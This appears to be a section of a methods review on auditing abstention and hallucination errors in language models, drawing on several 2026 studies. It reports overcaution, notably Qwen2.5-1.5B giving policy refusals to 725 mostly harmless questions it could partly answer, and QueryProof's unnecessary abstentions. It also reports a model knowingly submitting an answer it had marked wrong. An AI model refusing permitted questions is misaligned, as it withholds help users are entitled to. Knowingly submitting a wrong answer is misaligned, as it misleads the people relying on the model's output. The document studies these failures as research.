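### Faulty knowledge or a faulty gate

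Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, audited their own system, Aspect-Based Causal Abstention (ABCA), by examining what the reasoning contained. ABCA has a model consider a question from several angles before it replies. If the question is who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, for example, the literary angle leads to Quasimodo, while the historical angle may lead to real people. ABCA abstains if the angles lead to conflicting answers or mostly to "I don't know". Otherwise it merges the answers into one.

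Gemini-Pro, a Google model, reviewed the errors that ABCA made with GPT-4.1. When the system had wrongly abstained, Gemini checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. It labelled the error "gate too strong" if the answer was there and "discovery gap" if it wasn't. When the system had answered but should have abstained, Gemini first looked for angles that contradicted each other and labelled those cases "gate too weak". If it found none, it looked for doubt in any angle and labelled those cases "uncertainty ignored". It labelled the remaining cases "spurious fact".

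| Label | TruthfulQA | KUQ | AVeriTeC | AbstainQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate too strong | 10 | 5 | 120 | 39 | 174 |
| Discovery gap | 5 | 1 | 33 | 25 | 64 |
| Gate too weak | 0 | 25 | 31 | 26 | 82 |
| Uncertainty ignored | 0 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 29 |
| Spurious fact | 3 | 70 | 62 | 170 | 305 |

Spurious facts make up 47% of the 654 errors. They point to faulty knowledge more than to a faulty decision, because the angles produced the same wrong answer with no sign of doubt, so nothing triggered the abstention rule.

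However, this pattern holds for only two of the four datasets. On the other two, TruthfulQA and AVeriTeC, the most common label was "gate too strong". The KUQ figures are also doubtful. Another table in the same appendix lists 77 wrongful abstentions and 29 wrongful answers on KUQ, while the labels imply 6 and 100. The totals match, so one of the tables probably has errors in the wrong group. If there were only 29 wrongful answers, KUQ has at most 29 spurious facts, and spurious facts might not outnumber "gate too strong" errors overall.

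The test for "gate too strong" is also lenient. ABCA generates two lines of reasoning for each of up to five angles, so the correct answer has up to ten chances to appear. If each line independently had a 20% chance of containing it by luck, it would appear at least once in 89% of cases. On AVeriTeC, the model picks one of a few verdicts on a claim, so luck could easily account for part of the 120 cases there. Requiring the model to answer would have been a stricter test.

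### Correct answers marked wrong

To audit exact-match grading, Terven and colleagues sampled 150 replies from their comparison of training and filtering, half from TriviaQA and half from NQ-Open. The grading program had marked 64 replies as correct, 62 as wrong and 24 as abstentions. They agreed with every "correct" and "abstention" label, but found that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were right, and they couldn't settle three others.

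The 65% error rate comes from the sample and may not hold for all the answers that exact matching rejects. Terven and colleagues chose the sample by the program's mark and by which filters had released the answer, so some kinds of reply were more common in the sample than in the full test. Suppose that a grader rejects 1,000 answers and is wrong about 10% of 900 clear cases and 80% of 100 borderline ones, for a total of 170 mistakes (17%). An auditor who samples 30 answers from each group will find about 3 + 24 = 27 mistakes among 60 answers, or 45%. To recover the true rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its size, and Terven and colleagues don't give a weighted estimate. Their earlier audit, also of 150 replies but from other experiments, found only 11 correct answers that the program had rejected.

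ChatGPT proposed the labels, and one person reviewed all of them. The reviewer could see the reference answers but not the program's marks or which system had produced each reply. This review is enough to show that exact matching rejects valid answers, because anyone can check the individual cases. It can't measure how often a second reviewer would disagree or how much ChatGPT's suggestions influenced the first.

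Terven and colleagues also tested whether the study's conclusions depend on the labeling mistakes they found. With the corrected labels, the learned selector's lead over the calibrated filter on TriviaQA barely changed, from 0.0183 to 0.0180 points per question. On NQ-Open, the selector's score stayed negative, rising from −0.012 to −0.004. They corrected only the replies in the sample, so a full regrading could move the scores further.

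### What a parser leaves out

REIN's parser classifies each output as an answer, an explicit abstention or an invalid output. An output is invalid if its answer is missing or unreadable, it gives several conflicting answers, or it mixes an answer with an abstention. The parser reads only the final-answer part of the output, so doubt in the reasoning never counts as abstention. Even when every classification is correct, the results can therefore omit information an audit needs, such as that doubt.

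This rule works well for scoring because Huang and colleagues fixed it before the evaluation and it gives no credit to a model that expresses doubt but answers anyway. However, it doesn't show where an answer went wrong. In one of their examples, a model asked to solve x² − 4 = 0 drafts the answer 2, labels the draft "Wrong" because the roots are 2 and −2, and submits 2 anyway. The parser records an ordinary answer, just as it would if the model had never found the second root. Under the five questions above, this is a well-formed but wrong output, because the model had identified both roots but submitted only one.

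An audit can also group invalid outputs with abstentions. Huang and colleagues' table of draft outcomes lists 262 outputs as "IDK", but only 236 were explicit abstentions. The other 26 were invalid, including five that gave an answer only in the section where the model judges its draft. If all 26 came from correct drafts, only seven of the 33 correct drafts that ended as "IDK" led to abstentions. In another eight outputs, the model endorsed its own reasoning and then abstained. These are obvious candidates for unnecessary abstention, but the parser treats them like any other "I don't know".

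Such contradictions appeared in only 1.65% of outputs, so they hardly affect the scores. Resolving them in the model's favor raised its accuracy on answered questions from 78.6% to 78.9%. The rule matters much more in an audit of a few dozen lost answers.

### Counting several failures together

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) studies models that answer questions about long documents, and it comes close to counting all four failures together. A language model assigned each error to the first category that fit from an ordered list of eleven. The categories include declining a question, answering a question that the document can't settle, mentioning the correct answer without committing to it, and giving the right quantity in the wrong unit or format.

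The order of the categories matters here too, because "wrong value" comes before "wrong unit or format". An answer of 2,500 meters instead of 2.5 kilometers could fall under either, depending on how literally the judge reads "wrong value".

An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient mostly changed the type of error. Wrongful abstentions rose from 6.1% to 27.6% of answerable questions, while answers to unanswerable questions fell from 53.7% to 25.4%. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.3% of 120 replies, but that check covered only whether a reply was correct, not the category of an error.

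*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted outcomes for nine models on 1,080 questions, 213 of which had no supported answer. A program labeled each outcome using the reference answer and the parsed reply. The table shows six of the models. For these models, the outcomes not listed were correct abstentions.

| Model | Correct answer | "Unnecessary" abstention | Wrong answer | Answered the unanswerable | Refused on policy grounds |
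|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 419 | 49 | 399 | 16 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 383 | 31 | 453 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 297 | 312 | 258 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 359 | 1 | 506 | 189 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 240 | 285 | 342 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71 | 108 | 77 | 0 | 725 |

The parser could read every reply from these six models, so all their wrong answers were well formed in the broad sense. Some may be grading errors, because the grader required an exact match, including articles such as "the". The audit can't detect wrong finalisation, since the prompt left no room for reasoning.

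The program counted an abstention as unnecessary whenever the question had a reference answer, whether or not the model could have given it. A second run of three of the models removed the option to abstain, which tests whether they could have answered. Qwen2.5-3B got about 279 questions right, only 39 more than when it could abstain. Judging by that net gain, it could answer only about 14% of the 285 questions it had "unnecessarily" declined, and it didn't know the answers to most of the rest.

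Qwen2.5-1.5B has the opposite problem. It gave policy refusals to 725 questions, many of them harmless. The program classified the 114 refusals on unanswerable questions as missed abstentions instead. Without the option to refuse, the model got about 253 questions right instead of 71. Some of the extra correct answers were lucky guesses, because part of the test is multiple choice, but refusals whose label suggests a safety concern were evidently hiding usable knowledge.

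How an audit groups its labels can also change its main finding. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) classified every outcome for QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions from a database. QueryProof got 43 of 80 tasks right, and the paper names caution as the agent's largest failure, with 12 unnecessary abstentions and 4 needless requests for clarification. But the agent also answered 21 ambiguous or unanswerable questions instead of abstaining or asking for clarification. The paper splits these errors into three smaller groups, which makes the 12 abstentions look like the largest problem. It also reports zero "silent wrong answers", but that count covers only the answerable questions.

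### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree, so audits often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa has the same form as the correction for lucky guesses. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compared an automatic detector with three human annotators on whether 100 replies were abstentions. The detector counted 43 abstentions and the human majority counted 33. The detector and the majority agreed on 84% of the replies, compared with about 52% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.66. The three annotators agreed much better with one another (0.90 on a version of kappa for several annotators). Most of the detector's mistakes were replies it counted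 as abstentions because their reasoning dwelt on missing information, even though they ended in a definite answer. REIN's parser would count these replies as answers.

A model judge can estimate the overall abstention rate accurately while mislabelling individual replies. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), a model labelled 44% of 200 replies as abstentions, and human annotators labelled 46%. Their labels matched on only 89% of the replies (kappa 0.78). These figures imply that the model wrongly counted about nine replies as abstentions and missed about 13 real ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but an auditor sorting individual failures would start with about 22 wrong labels.

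Agreement tends to fall as the labels become finer. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of facts that a model holds but doesn't state, two people labeled the results of an experiment. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 with two labels and 0.54 with five. Discussion can raise agreement. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 71% of a first set of 21 failures, and on 88% overall after discussing the definitions. The increase shows that they learned to apply the same rules, but not that the rules were right.

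*Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reports agreement of 0.94 to 0.98 (kappa) on replies from 17 models. Its guidelines count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, and as an error if the model expresses doubt. An audit that called every false answer a hallucination could reach equally high agreement but report a much higher hallucination rate.

### From a label to a cause

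Failures with the same label can have different causes. In one example from *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, a model was asked how much time people spend with family and friends, according to a chart in a document. It declined to answer when it received only the document's text, but correctly answered 21% when it received an image of the page. The model was right to decline the first time because the text extraction software had lost the chart.

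Across the answerable questions, adding page images to the extracted text cut abstentions from 17.2% to 6.2%. With the images included, an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking raised abstentions to 27.7% and lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 41.4%. Accuracy recovered to 53.0% when the prompt also asked the model to reason first, so the model had been able to answer many of the questions it missed under the abstention instruction. In an audit, an abstention caused by a chart lost in text extraction would get the same label as one caused by a cautious prompt, but the remedies are different. The researchers could separate these causes because they changed one part of the system at a time.

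Even a complete record of a failure may not show its cause. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly when forced to, but otherwise abstains because its confidence is 60% and the threshold is 75%. Its confidence may be too low, or the threshold may be too strict for its confidence scale. *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking study, proposes separate labels for these two faults but doesn't apply them. Telling the faults apart requires calibration data from many questions.

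Interventions inside the network can test a more specific cause. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports ablations on 25 prompts where the researchers believed the model was suppressing a fact. They ablated a targeted part of the network and, as a control, a random part. Annotators judged the resulting answers without knowing which ablation had produced them. On one prompt, the targeted ablation corrected the answer and the random one did not, which is evidence that the targeted part helped to cause the failure. On another, neither ablation changed the answer, so the test does not support the "suppressed" label for that prompt.
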